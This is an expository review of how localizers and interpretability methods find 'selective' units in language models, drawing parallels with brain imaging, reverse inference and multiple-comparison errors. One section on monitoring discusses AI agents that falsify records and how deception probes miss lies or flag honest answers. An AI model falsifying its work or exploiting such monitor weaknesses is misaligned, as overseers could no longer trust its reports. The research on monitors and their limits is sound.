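Three groups of phenomena concern agreement. A verb has to agree with its subject, a determiner with its noun ("these cats"), and a word like "themselves" with whatever it refers to. The table gives the average share of the selected units that two phenomena have in common, where chance would produce about 1%:

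| Comparison | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Two phenomena of determiner–noun agreement | 69% |
| Two phenomena of subject–verb agreement | 40% |
| Two phenomena of agreement for words like "themselves" | 23% |
| Phenomena from different groups of agreement | 15–23% |
| Agreement and other grammatical phenomena | 6–8% |
| Agreement and odd word choices | 13% |

The units tied to different agreement phenomena overlap more with one another than with those tied to the rest of grammar, which suggests that agreement is a meaningful category for these models. Within several other categories from linguistic theory, such as quantifiers, the units for different phenomena overlapped very little. No unit in any model was in the top 1% for all 67 phenomena, which counts against a general-purpose grammar module.

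The last row of the table complicates this conclusion. The researchers made the odd word choices by replacing a noun or verb with another of similar length and frequency, leaving the grammar intact. The units that responded to these replacements overlapped with the agreement units by 13%, close to the 15% at the low end of the overlap between different groups of agreement. Kryvosheieva and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the agreement units mainly capture grammar. Still, some of the shared units may respond to anything unexpected in a sentence. The localizer reads activations at the last token, which often comes after the error, so it can pick up units that respond to an error as well as units that apply the rule.

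The researchers tested whether the models need these units by selecting them with half of the sentence pairs for a phenomenon, then measuring accuracy on the other half with the units disabled. The selected units mattered more than random ones on average, but hardly at all in DeepSeek-7B. Gemma-3-4B lost the most accuracy, followed by Mistral-7B at about 13 points, and the other four models lost 4 to 6 points. As with the moral localizer, losses were no larger for phenomena with more repeatable selections.

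These ablations tested each phenomenon by disabling only its own units. They don't show whether disabling the units for subject–verb agreement also harms determiner–noun agreement, as we would expect if both rules depend on the shared units. The claim that agreement phenomena share a mechanism is therefore based on some of the same units responding to each, and Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge that it needs further causal tests.

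The pattern of overlap is fairly robust. It persisted when the researchers selected 0.5% or 5% of units instead of 1%. Units selected with one collection of sentences also overlapped more than chance with those selected from three other collections. Within layers, the researchers found that agreement relied mostly on the MLPs, while phenomena that link distant words relied more on attention.

In Gemma-3-4B, the agreement units selected by the localizer overlapped by about 10% between English and Russian and by 2% between English and Chinese. Across 57 languages, pairs with more similar grammar shared more units for subject–verb agreement. This would be hard to explain if the selected units only reflected how the English test sentences were built.

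### Faces, objects and scenes in image networks

Dobs and colleagues (2022), in an experiment summarized in *A tale of two lexica*, trained two image networks of the same design, one to recognize faces and the other to recognize objects. Each network did worse at the other's task, which suggests that the two tasks benefit from different features. This is one reason to expect specialized units in image networks, and to look there for a counterpart of the face area.

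Finding face-selective units doesn't show that a network can recognize faces, however. *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks* (Song, Baek and colleagues, 2020) compared responses to faces and to 15 other classes of image in a version of AlexNet with shuffled weights. It found face-selective units even though the network had learned nothing. *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* describes similar findings for number. Units that respond to a particular quantity of items appear in networks trained only to recognize objects and in untrained networks.

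In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) applied visual and cognitive localizers to a single large model, Topo-Omni. They built it from Qwen2.5-Omni, which accepts text, images and sound. They gave its units positions on a flat sheet, then trained it further so that neighbouring units would respond alike, as neighbouring cells in the cortex do.

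They then ran the localizers that Marvi and colleagues had used on people, choosing units with half of the data and measuring responses with the other half. The table gives the selectivity of the resulting regions as *d′*, the measure defined in the first section:

| Function | Localizer contrast | *d′* |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Sentences and non-words | 1.39 |
| Effort | Mathematical questions and questions about stories | 0.54 |
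| Faces | Faces and objects | 0.36 |
| Scenes | Scenes and objects | 0.21 |
| Bodies | Bodies and objects | 0.21 |
| Written words | Words and objects | 0.19 |
| Theory of mind | False beliefs and false photographs | 0.15 |
| Objects | Objects and words | 0.14 |

All of these preferences are highly significant, but most are small. For theory of mind, the test compared the two conditions across 598 units and gave a *t* of about 25, because most of the units respond more strongly to the same condition. The difference in each unit is only 15% of the usual variation in its response. The value for effort may also partly reflect subject matter, since mathematical questions differ from questions about stories in much more than difficulty.

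The response profile of the model's face region correlated at 0.88 with that of the human face area across ten conditions. The correlation for the object region was about as high, while those for scenes and written words were around 0.6 and not statistically significant. A version of the model trained without the spatial rule matched the human profiles to a similar degree. The rule groups selective units into patches, as in cortex, but doesn't seem to make their response profiles more like human ones.

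To match the analysis of brains, the researchers later restricted their search for visual regions to the part of the model that processes images. Without that restriction, they also found selective units in the part that processes language. They report that driving or suppressing a patch selectively biases or impairs perception, which neither the AlexNet experiment nor a matching profile could show. They also used the model to find patches that respond to animals and to natural landscapes, then found matching responses in brain scans of people watching films.

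### What separates the successes from the failures?

The ablation experiments on language models differ in several ways that might explain their results:

| Function | Items per condition | Are the tests like the localizer? | Extra damage from selected units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 240 | Partly | Large, in all 10 models |
| Grammatical phenomena | 500 | Yes, new pairs of the same kind | Clear on average, almost none in one of 7 models |
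| Effort | 100 | No, much broader mathematics | Reported in 3 of 10 models, then none overall in the larger test |
| Theory of mind, original stories | 10 | Mostly | Reported in 4 of 10 models, then none overall in the larger test |
| Theory of mind, new stories | 100 | Partly | Small, and only for 3 of 8 localizers |

The original theory-of-mind localizer probably had trouble partly because it used only ten stories. Ten are enough to find the regions in a person, but a language model has far more candidate units, so chance can affect which ones are selected, as a later section explains. Having too few items can't be the whole explanation, though. The arithmetic localizer failed too, despite having 100 problems per condition, and the moral localizer selected units consistently, but disabling them did no special damage.

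A closely matched contrast doesn't guarantee damage either. The loose contrast between sentences and non-words produced the largest losses, perhaps because a loose contrast can select units that serve many purposes, and losing those would harm a model most. Closely matched contrasts, like the two questions about Nora's offer, are valuable because they narrow the possible explanations for any effect.

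A localizer's success seems to depend less on how broad the function is than on whether the function exists in the network in the same form as in the brain. Language is broad, and its localizer worked. Effort may have no counterpart in a transformer, which performs the same sequence of layer computations on each token whether the problem is easy or hard. A person's brain regions can work harder at 151 + 192 than at 7 + 15, but a model that has to answer with a single letter cannot. The localizer would still return units, because hard and easy problems would activate different ones.

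Disabling units can't impair a model on a task it already can't do, so the test can't produce a useful result for Falcon-7B on MATH, where the intact model scored 25%, the same as guessing. Even when a model does a task well, disabling the selected units may do no more damage than disabling random ones. Qwen2.5-7B answered 98% of the false-belief questions correctly, and disabling its selected units lowered its score by about 4 points, compared with 5 for random units.

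Han and colleagues found a double dissociation between language and formal reasoning, so some large models do have separable units for formal reasoning. The arithmetic localizer therefore probably failed more because of the contrast it used than because the networks lack such units. For social reasoning, even their method found no significant dissociation, and these models may have no separate set of units for it.

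## What do a component's preferred inputs reveal about its function?

After a localizer selects a set of units, researchers still have to find out what those units respond to. They can test the units under newly designed conditions, present the same content in another format, or search a large collection of text for whatever activates the units most. Each approach rules out different explanations of the response, but none shows what the rest of the network does with the units' output.

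### Planned conditions and new formats

In a planned set of inputs, each condition tests a rival explanation. *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?* (Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues, 2026) reviews several examples from the brain. The theory-of-mind regions respond strongly to stories about a character's beliefs even when no question follows, so the response doesn't come from preparing an answer. The language regions respond as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sensible sentence, which counts against the idea that they check whether a sentence could be true.

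The most informative conditions are often categories that the original contrast left out, such as bodies or animals for a unit selected with faces and objects. But a planned set of conditions can only rule out explanations that someone thought of. If the input that activates a unit most strongly belongs to a category missing from the set, the unit's response profile won't show it.

Interpreting a preference also requires a baseline. Suppose a brain region's signal falls 0.2% below its resting baseline for descriptions of places and 0.5% below it for descriptions of people. The region "prefers" places, although both kinds of text suppress it. Casto and colleagues think it is hard to argue that such a region plays an important role in processing either, though they don't rule it out. A language model has no resting state to serve as a baseline, and a unit whose activation is always around 40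 is never off. A unit's profile is therefore better evidence of differences between conditions than of whether the unit is "engaged" in any of them.

Presenting the same content in another format tests whether a component responds to the content or to the format. The theory-of-mind regions also respond to silent films that require viewers to think about what a character has in mind. Verbs like "believe" can't explain this response, because the films have no spoken words. But something else that stories and films share, such as people interacting, could still explain it.

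For a language model, the simplest change of format is rewording. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) tested a direction (a weighted combination of units) that was meant to track honesty. It measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. On the original questions, the AUC was at least 0.9997. When the researchers replaced some words, restructured the questions, or translated them into another language and back, it fell to between 0.52 and 0.59.

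*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports a similar weakness in signals of truthfulness across several datasets and model families. The signals degraded under superficial changes even for questions the models answered correctly on a standard test, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the degradation.

### Trying to break a label

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) combined these tests to study features from sparse autoencoders. Other researchers had labelled some of these "reasoning features" because they were more active in step-by-step solutions than in direct answers. But step-by-step solutions also contain more words like "wait" and "therefore", so this comparison can't show whether a feature responds to reasoning or to those words.

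Ma and colleagues tested the 100 features with the largest difference in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, and no feature passed every test. They first inserted a few of the words that most strongly activated each feature into text that contained no reasoning, which activated between 45% and 90% of the features, depending on the combination. For the features that were harder to trigger, they had a language model write ordinary passages that activated the feature and reword reasoning passages so that they no longer activated it.

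They also give a mathematical reason to expect this. Training penalizes a sparse autoencoder for activating its features. In their simplified model, the penalty shrinks every value by a fixed amount and sets any value smaller than that to zero. Suppose reasoning text adds 3 in a direction for the word "wait" and 0.3 in each of 100 other directions, which together carry the reasoning itself. The two parts are equally large when measured by the sum of squares, since $3^2 = 9$ and $100 \times 0.3^2 = 9$. If the penalty shrinks each value by 0.5, the value for "wait" falls to 2.5 and the other hundred become zero.

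The results don't rule out that these models can reason, or that a feature for "wait" plays a part when they do. Reasoning may be spread over many features, none of which would pass the tests alone. A counterexample written to make a feature respond wrongly also doesn't show how often the feature would do so in ordinary use, which matters for monitoring.

### The interpretability illusion

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues at Google found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) that a list of the inputs that activate a component most can be seriously misleading. They studied BERT, an early language model that many researchers used to turn sentences into lists of numbers. For each of 768 units in its last layer, they searched four collections of text for the sentences that activated the unit most.

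In a set of questions posted online, the sentences that activated unit 221 most strongly asked about the meaning of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences began with dates and described historical events. In novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and bags. Someone who saw only one of these lists could have labelled the unit confidently, but the label would have depended on which list they saw.

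To find out how common this was, they had two people look for patterns within many lists of ten sentences, without knowing whether each list came from a component or was a random sample. Both people found a pattern in 80% of the lists for units and 14% of the random samples. Units averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

The researchers also tested directions with random weights, which nobody would expect to represent anything. Both people found patterns in 82% of the lists of top inputs for those directions. A clear theme among a component's top inputs is therefore almost no evidence that the component is special, at least in this model.

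Bolukbasi and colleagues identify three causes. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be close together and share a topic. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own part of activation space, so the furthest sentences in one collection needn't resemble those in another. Finally, people differ in how readily they see patterns. One annotator found about 0.5 patterns per list, while another found 1.6.

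A few odd sentences also appeared in the top tens of many units. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 units, and the most unusual 1% of the online questions filled 48% of all top-ten places. The illusion remained when the researchers removed these outliers, so they don't explain it.

Some units did track something consistent, but researchers had to look at the whole range of activations to find it. For about 1.6% of pairings of a unit and a common word, the word became steadily more frequent, or steadily rarer, in all four collections as the unit's activation rose. Chance alone would produce this for fewer than one pairing in a million.

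### How well do written descriptions predict activity?

A large model can have millions of features, too many for people to label, so researchers now use language models to describe them. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) outlines the usual procedure. A language model receives passages from across a feature's range of activations and writes a description of perhaps 10 to 20 tokens. Another model then tries to predict the feature's activity in new text from the description alone.

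In *simulation scoring*, the second model predicts how active the feature will be, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. For one feature of Llama-3.1-8B, *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.67 over 24 new cases, so the predictions account for about 45% of the variation (0.67 squared). In *detection scoring*, the model only predicts whether a passage will activate the feature. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that a system using detection scoring cut the cost about 150-fold, partly by switching to openly available models.

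The examples used to write a feature's description affect how well it predicts when the feature activates. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) tested descriptions of 512 features. Descriptions based on real text correctly matched 71% of new passages that activated the feature. Those based on text generated to activate the feature matched only 38%, although they were also less likely to match passages that didn't activate it. Perhaps the generated examples were so extreme that the descriptions became too narrow.

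Descriptions can also be too broad, and random passages are a poor test for this. If a feature responds only to rental contracts, the description "legal text" will still correctly predict that it is inactive on recipes and football reports. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore adds harder cases, in which a similar feature is active but the one under test is not. If a feature has several unrelated triggers, a single description may cover only one of them. To address this, *SAGE* (2025) proposes several explanations and repeatedly tests and revises them.

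Another check is to write new text from the description and see whether it activates the feature. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) had a language model write five sentences that should activate each feature and five that shouldn't. A description passed if the first five produced a higher average activation. Among descriptions based on top-activating text, about 86% passed for MLP units in one Llama model, but only about 57% passed for sparse features in the residual stream of Gemma-2. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a description fails automatically if its sparse feature doesn't activate on any of the ten sentences. Even so, published descriptions of sparse features need checking before use.

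### What later layers do with the output

Even a perfect description of the inputs that activate a component would leave out its effect on the model's output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that is active in sentences about business and competition. When they amplified it, the model produced more words related to war. The feature seems to promote "war" in business settings, as in "trade war" and "bidding war", which can't be inferred from its inputs or its outputs alone. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a feature that is active on the word "on" and certain verbs, but mainly makes the model produce phrases such as "based on".

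To measure this gap, Gur-Arieh and colleagues amplified a feature while the model continued openings such as "I think", then did the same with two random features. A second language model picked which of the three sets of text matched the first feature's description, so guessing would be right a third of the time. For residual features in Gemma-2, it chose correctly in about 49% of cases when the description was based on top-activating text, and in about 57% when it was based on the words the feature most directly promotes.

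The researchers also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features whose descriptions had passed both tests. In 41% of cases the descriptions were similar, and in 23% they described different aspects that made sense together. In another 23% the promoted words expressed a broader idea than the activating text, and in 13% the descriptions had no clear relation. Monitoring a model and editing it might therefore require different labels for the same feature.

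Looking at the words a feature promotes can also uncover inputs that the text collection lacks. Many features appear "dead" because nothing in the collection activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts based on the words these features promote, and activated 62% of the "dead" features in the residual stream but only 9% of those in the MLPs.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) separate three claims that are easily confused. A component may carry information that nothing later in the network uses, like the unit in the arithmetic example that responded to every sum but had no effect on the answer. It may carry information that affects the behaviour. Or it may perform a specific operation. An effect on behaviour alone doesn't establish this third claim, since many operations could produce the same effect.

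To test whether a component performs an operation, they recommend predicting which later quantities should and should not change when the component is disturbed. Suppose a unit is thought to record where a character believes an object is. Setting the unit to its value for another location should then change the model's answer to "Where will she look?" but not to "Where is the object?" If both answers change, the unit may be tracking objects, and if neither does, the model may not use it for this task. The same stories could activate the unit in all three cases.

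### Reverse inference

Many researchers want to infer what a system is doing from a component's response. In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), the psychologist Russell Poldrack complained of an "epidemic" of such reasoning in brain imaging. One paper he criticized compared brain activity in mother rats while they suckled their pups and after they received cocaine. A region associated with reward was more active during suckling, and the researchers concluded that suckling is more rewarding. But if other processes also activate that region, one of them may explain the difference.

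How far activity supports such a conclusion depends on Bayes' rule:

$$P(F \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid F)\,P(F)}{P(A \mid F)\,P(F) + P(A \mid \text{not } F)\,P(\text{not } F)}$$

Here $F$ means that the system is performing the function, and $A$ means that the component is active. $P(F)$ is the *base rate*, how often the system performs the function overall.

Suppose 10% of prompts call for social reasoning, and a component in a language model is active on 90% of those prompts and 30% of the others. Out of 1,000 prompts, it would be active on 90 of the 100 that call for social reasoning and 270 of the other 900. The component is three times as likely to be active on a social prompt as on any other, but only 25% of the prompts on which it is active (90 of 360) call for social reasoning.

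The ratio of the two activation rates, here 90/30 = 3, is the *Bayes factor*. It measures how much the activity should shift our belief, regardless of the base rate. By a common convention, a factor below 3 is weak evidence and one above 10 is strong.

Poldrack estimated the Bayes factor for a part of Broca's area, which researchers often treat as a sign of language. He used a database of 3,222 comparisons between conditions from published imaging papers:

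| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Region active | 166 | 199 |
| Region not active | 703 | 2,154 |
| Share active | 19% | 8% |

The Bayes factor is about 2.3, so if the probability of language was 50% beforehand, activity in the region raises it to only 69%. Most of the comparisons in the database that activated the region weren't about language. The factor also depends on the region's size, falling from 4.5 for a cube 4 mm wide to 1.7 for one 40 mm wide. These estimates are rough because the database sorted experiments into broad categories, and some tasks not classed as language may have involved it.

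Researchers can make a similar unsupported inference when they compare models with brains. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) warns that a model's activity can match a brain's without the model using the same process, and notes that a model without special training on neuroscience could also approximate the brain patterns.

### When is the inference sound?

Casto and colleagues defend reverse inference for highly selective regions. If the face area became active while someone read a novel, they would take it as strong evidence that the reader was picturing a face. They would infer very little from activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, which many different tasks engage. They add that researchers should localize the region in each person, and that the best evidence is a response about as large as the one to the region's usual inputs. The size of the response matters because the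 face area also responds, more weakly, to objects.

Bayes' rule supports this defence and also shows how selective a component has to be. Each entry in the table below gives the chance that the model is performing the function when the component is active, assuming the component is active on 90% of prompts that call for the function.

| Active on other prompts | Base rate 10% | Base rate 1% | Base rate 0.1% |
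|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 3% | 77% | 23% | 3% |
| 1% | 91% | 48% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 47% |

If a function is common, a component that wrongly activates on 1% of other prompts is good enough. If the function occurs only once in a thousand prompts, a component that wrongly activates on even 0.1% of the others will produce about as many false alarms as correct activations.

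A localizer doesn't measure these rates. The unit described earlier averaged 1.0 for sentences and 0.8 for non-words, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and had a $t$ of 4.4. If its activations follow a bell curve and we count anything above 0.9 as active, it is active for 58% of sentences and 42% of non-words. Its Bayes factor is therefore only about 1.4, despite the high $t$-value.

To make a sound reverse inference about a model, researchers need to choose a threshold and measure how often the component crosses it in text similar to what the model handles in actual use. A matched control condition is too narrow for this, because false alarms can come from any kind of text, including code, poetry and other languages. The rates also need to stay similar when the text is reworded, and researchers should measure them again whenever the model or its uses change. Researchers can also strengthen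 the inference with other evidence. Poldrack cites a study of moral dilemmas that used response times as well as brain activity to argue that emotion was involved.

### Watching a component for unwanted behaviour

People who monitor AI systems make reverse inferences whenever they treat a component's activity as a warning of, say, deception. *AgentDecept* (2026) shows how demanding this is by testing a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, that was meant to detect when an AI agent falsifies something. The probe's AUC was 0.979, close to the maximum of 1. But with the threshold set to give false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, it detected 56.8% of the cases, and at 1% only 18.9%.

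Suppose an agent falsifies something in 100 out of 10,000 tasks, and treat the false-alarm rates as if they applied to whole tasks:

| False-alarm rate | Cases caught | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 57 | 198 | 22% |
| 1% | 19 | 99 | 16% |

The stricter threshold makes each alarm less reliable, because it halves the false alarms but loses two thirds of the real cases. The numbers would probably be worse in practice, since a task with many turns has many chances to set off a false alarm. The probe could still help reviewers choose what to check. At the 2% threshold, they would read about 255 tasks instead of 10,000 and find more than half of the falsifications.

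These alarms also come from a different model than the one being judged. The agents ran on Gemini, but the probe read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed records of what the agents had done. The result therefore shows that a second model's activations can help to identify falsification in a record. It doesn't show whether Gemini has a component that is active when it falsifies.

Even a probe that reads the right model may respond to something other than the behaviour it is meant to detect. Researchers often train lie-detection probes on a model instructed to be honest in some cases and deceptive in others. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) found that such probes didn't consistently rank a model's actual lies above its honest answers in a game. In a control experiment, the researchers inserted responses that made no claim about the value in question, so the model could not lie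 about it. The probes still separated the honest instructions from the deceptive ones. A monitor built on such a probe could flag an honest answer because the prompt mentioned deception, and miss a lie the model told without being instructed to.

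## How does searching many components create false findings?

A localizer run on LLaMA-3-8B tests all 131,072 of its units, and a search that large will find units that look selective even if none are. This is called *multiple comparisons*, and it arises because the more tests a researcher runs, the more of them pass by chance. *Circular analysis* is a separate mistake, in which a researcher uses the same data to select units and to measure them. It overstates how strongly the units respond, because chance helped produce the high scores that got them selected.

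### A search with nothing to find

Suppose no unit in the model responds differently to sentences and non-words. Each unit's two averages will still differ slightly, because they come from a sample of only 240 texts of each kind. The *t*-value expresses this difference in standard errors, the typical size of a chance difference. The *t*-values will then form a bell curve centred on zero with a spread of 1.

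At the usual threshold of *p* < 0.05, about 6,550 units pass. There is roughly an even chance that at least one unit reaches a *t* of 4.4. The unit described earlier, which averaged 1.0 for sentences and 0.8 for non-words, had the same *t*-value. A researcher who tested only that unit could be confident its preference was real, but one who found it by searching the whole model could not.

Now suppose the researcher selects the top 1%, about 1,310 units. On the bell curve these are the units above 2.33, and their average is the height of the curve at that point divided by the share selected:

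$$\frac{0.0267}{0.01} \approx 2.7$$

If each unit's activations have a standard deviation of 0.5, one standard error is 0.0456, so the selected units' average activation appears to be about 0.12 higher for sentences. With 480 new texts, this difference drops to zero, apart from chance variation. The top-1% rule can't reveal the problem, because it always selects 1,310 units.

Using fewer texts makes the false preference larger. The last column below gives the chance that a unit with a real preference of 0.2 reaches the top 1%, if hardly any other units have one:

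| Texts per condition | Apparent preference of the top 1% when no unit has one | Chance of selecting a unit with a real preference of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 7% |
| 100 | 0.19 | 69% |
| 240 | 0.12 | 98% |
| 500 | 0.08 | over 99% |

The original theory-of-mind localizer used ten texts per condition. At that sample size, units selected by luck appear to have three times the preference of the truly selective unit, and the localizer will usually miss that unit.

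Ablation can reveal when units were selected by chance. Such units are in effect a random sample, so disabling them should do no more damage than disabling random units. Chance selection therefore can't explain the large losses from disabling language-selective units, but it could explain some of the failures with ten stories.

These figures are calculated as if units varied independently, but a value in a transformer's residual stream often changes little from one layer to the next. In the extreme case, each position would hold the same value in all 32 layers, and the 131,072 units would be 4,096 values counted 32 times. On average, 6,550 units would still pass, but the usual range across sets of texts would widen from 6,400–6,700 to 5,700–7,400. A single position that passed by chance would also fill 32 places in the selection, and could easily look like a preference that runs through the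 whole network.

Correlation between units also complicates the check on new texts. If 1,310 units have no signal and are independent, their average *t*-value should stay within about 0.06 of zero. If they instead behave like 41 independent values, each repeated 32 times, the average could easily reach 0.3. A test that treats every correlated unit as a separate observation will therefore make chance results look significant. The *t* of 25 for Topo-Omni's theory-of-mind region probably overstates the evidence, because training encouraged neighbouring units to respond alike. It is safer to average the selected units' responses to each text, then compare the texts.

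### The salmon and the double dippers

For *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They compared the signal during the photographs with the signal at rest. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed a threshold of *p* < 0.001, and some of them formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. When the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no voxels passed, even at a threshold of 0.25.

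False positives tend to appear in clusters, because the standard analysis blurs the scan and makes neighbouring voxels alike. Ignoring small clusters therefore doesn't reliably avoid false positives, though some researchers thought it would. In a later journal article on the salmon, Bennett and colleagues counted how often researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. In the journal *NeuroImage*, 74% of the relevant studies from 2008 did, compared with 9 of 42 posters at one conference session.

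Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) showed in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* that correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't prevent circular analysis. They used scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They used all the data to select voxels that distinguished any two conditions, then trained a simple classifier on half of the data and tested it on the other half. The classifier identified both the kind of object and the judgement with over 90% accuracy, but it did equally well when they replaced the scans with random numbers.

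The researchers had split the data too late, after using the test half to help choose the voxels. When they selected voxels without the test data, accuracy fell to chance for the random numbers and the judgement, but only to about 75% for the kind of object, so the circular analysis had made a real effect and spurious ones look equally strong.

Another set of simulations included a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B, but not to condition D. The researchers located the region by comparing A with D, with a proper correction for multiple tests. When they measured it in the same data, it responded significantly more to A than to B in 20 of 100 simulations, although only about 5 should have done so by chance. The region was real, but the difference between A and B appeared too often because the selection had favoured voxels where noise raised the response to A.

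This work also qualifies Friston and Henson's argument that selecting voxels by one effect doesn't bias tests of another. Suppose a researcher selects voxels by their total response to A and B, then tests the difference between A and B. If there is more data for A, the average for B is noisier, so noise will have raised B more often than A in the selected voxels, and the comparison will favour B.

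Circular analysis was common at the time. Kriegeskorte and colleagues found at least one case in 42% of 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals had published in 2008, though they didn't think that all these papers' main claims were wrong. In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (2009), Vul, Harris and colleagues calculated that measurement error should keep correlations between brain activity and traits such as anxiety below about 0.74, yet many papers reported higher ones. They surveyed the researchers behind 53 papers. For 28 of these papers, the researchers had selected voxels because they correlated with the trait, then reported the correlation in those same voxels.

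To illustrate the mistake, Vul and colleagues compared temperatures on an Alaskan island with the prices of 3,315 stocks over ten trading days. They kept only the stocks with the strongest correlations, which averaged −0.87.

*Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009) replied to Vul et al. that searching the whole brain for correlations is a valid one-step test, and that the Vul survey had asked only how researchers plotted their results. Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"*, called the argument overstated and its main points already familiar. A properly corrected search can show that a correlation exists, but the correlation in the selected voxels will still be too high on average, and most readers will take it as a measure of the effect's strength.

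### A network that has learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, first posted in December 2025, describes similar false findings in artificial networks. The researchers gave BERT random weights, so it had learned nothing, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. They averaged the activations over each sentence and found each layer's *principal components*, the directions along which activations vary most. Some of these correlated with whether the review was positive or negative, at *p* < 0.05. A probe trained on the same activations also predicted the sentiment with some success.

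The researchers call this the easy case, because correcting for multiple comparisons would remove the individual correlations. A result that is well above chance but no better than a random network's is harder to deal with. A probe can do well on a random network because the network still represents different words differently. If "terrible" and "wonderful" produce different activations, the probe can learn which activations go with bad reviews, even though the network does not represent sentiment.

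The paper separates four ways in which an explanation can fail:

- *Estimation error*: the result depends on which texts, random seeds or settings the researcher happened to use. Units that pass a test by luck are an example.
- *Misspecification*: even the best explanation of the kind under consideration fits badly. This can happen when a researcher looks for individual units but the network spreads the function across many directions.
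- *Non-identifiability*: several incompatible explanations fit equally well, as when different circuits can each account for the same task.
- *Claim mismatch*: the researcher measures one thing and makes a claim about another, for example by showing that a probe can read sentiment from a network and concluding that the network computes it.

Standard statistical methods can address estimation error, and comparing results with a null model, such as a random network, can expose much of the claim mismatch. The researchers consider non-identifiability the deeper problem because measuring the same quantities more precisely won't solve it.

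They propose a test that repeats the whole analysis on $B$ networks with random weights:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as high}}{B + 1}$$

With 100 random networks, the lowest possible *p*-value is about 0.01. Even 20 are enough to get just below 0.05.

Probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random copies. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers beat the random copies. The researchers also used probes on Pythia-160M, a small language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time they randomized the layers but kept the trained *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent tokens before the first layer. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and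 probes on the output of the random layers explained about 38%. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than that.

The sentiment result doesn't mean that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. Hupé (2015) points out in *Statistical inferences under the Null hypothesis* that significance tests can reject the assumption of no effect but can't confirm it. The trained network's advantage over the random copies also tended to grow in later layers, and it might be significant in a larger experiment.

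### Measuring on separate texts

The simplest remedy for circular analysis is to select units with one set of texts and measure them with another. Researchers can also use *cross-validation*, dividing the texts into several parts and setting aside each in turn for measurement. Kriegeskorte and colleagues stress that the selection has to be repeated each time, using only the other parts.

The two sets also have to be independent. If a researcher writes 1,000 stories from 20 templates and splits them at random, both halves will contain stories from the same templates. A unit that responds to an odd phrase in one template could then pass in both halves. Keeping all the stories from each template in the same half avoids this, but it won't reveal a flaw that all the templates share, such as longer words in the target condition.

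Grouping units can cause the same problem as selecting them. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for when writing or reviewing* gives an example in which researchers sort neurons by their activity before a treatment. Neurons that started low tend to rise and those that started high tend to fall, even if the treatment does nothing. Similarly, if a researcher picks a model's most selective units, trains the model further, and measures the units with new texts, their selectivity will probably fall even if the training had no effect on it. The researcher could get a fair baseline by also measuring the units with new texts before the training.

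### Correcting for the number of tests

Researchers can correct for multiple comparisons by controlling the *family-wise error rate*, the chance of any false positive in the search. To keep it at 5%, they can divide the *p*-value threshold for each unit by 131,072, which requires a *t* of about 5.1. This is stricter than necessary when units are correlated, as Bennett and colleagues note for voxels. If the units were really 4,096 values counted 32 times, a *p*-value threshold 32 times higher would keep the error rate at 5%.

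A more lenient approach controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the units that pass. The researcher ranks the units from smallest *p*-value to largest and finds the last unit whose *p*-value is at most $0.05 \times k / 131{,}072$, where $k$ is its position in the ranking. That unit and all those ranked before it pass. For 1,310 units to pass, the 1,310th would need a *p*-value of about 0.0005 or less. If the model contains no signal, the 1,310th *p*-value will be about 0.01, and the procedure will usually return no units, while the top-1% rule would return 1,310.

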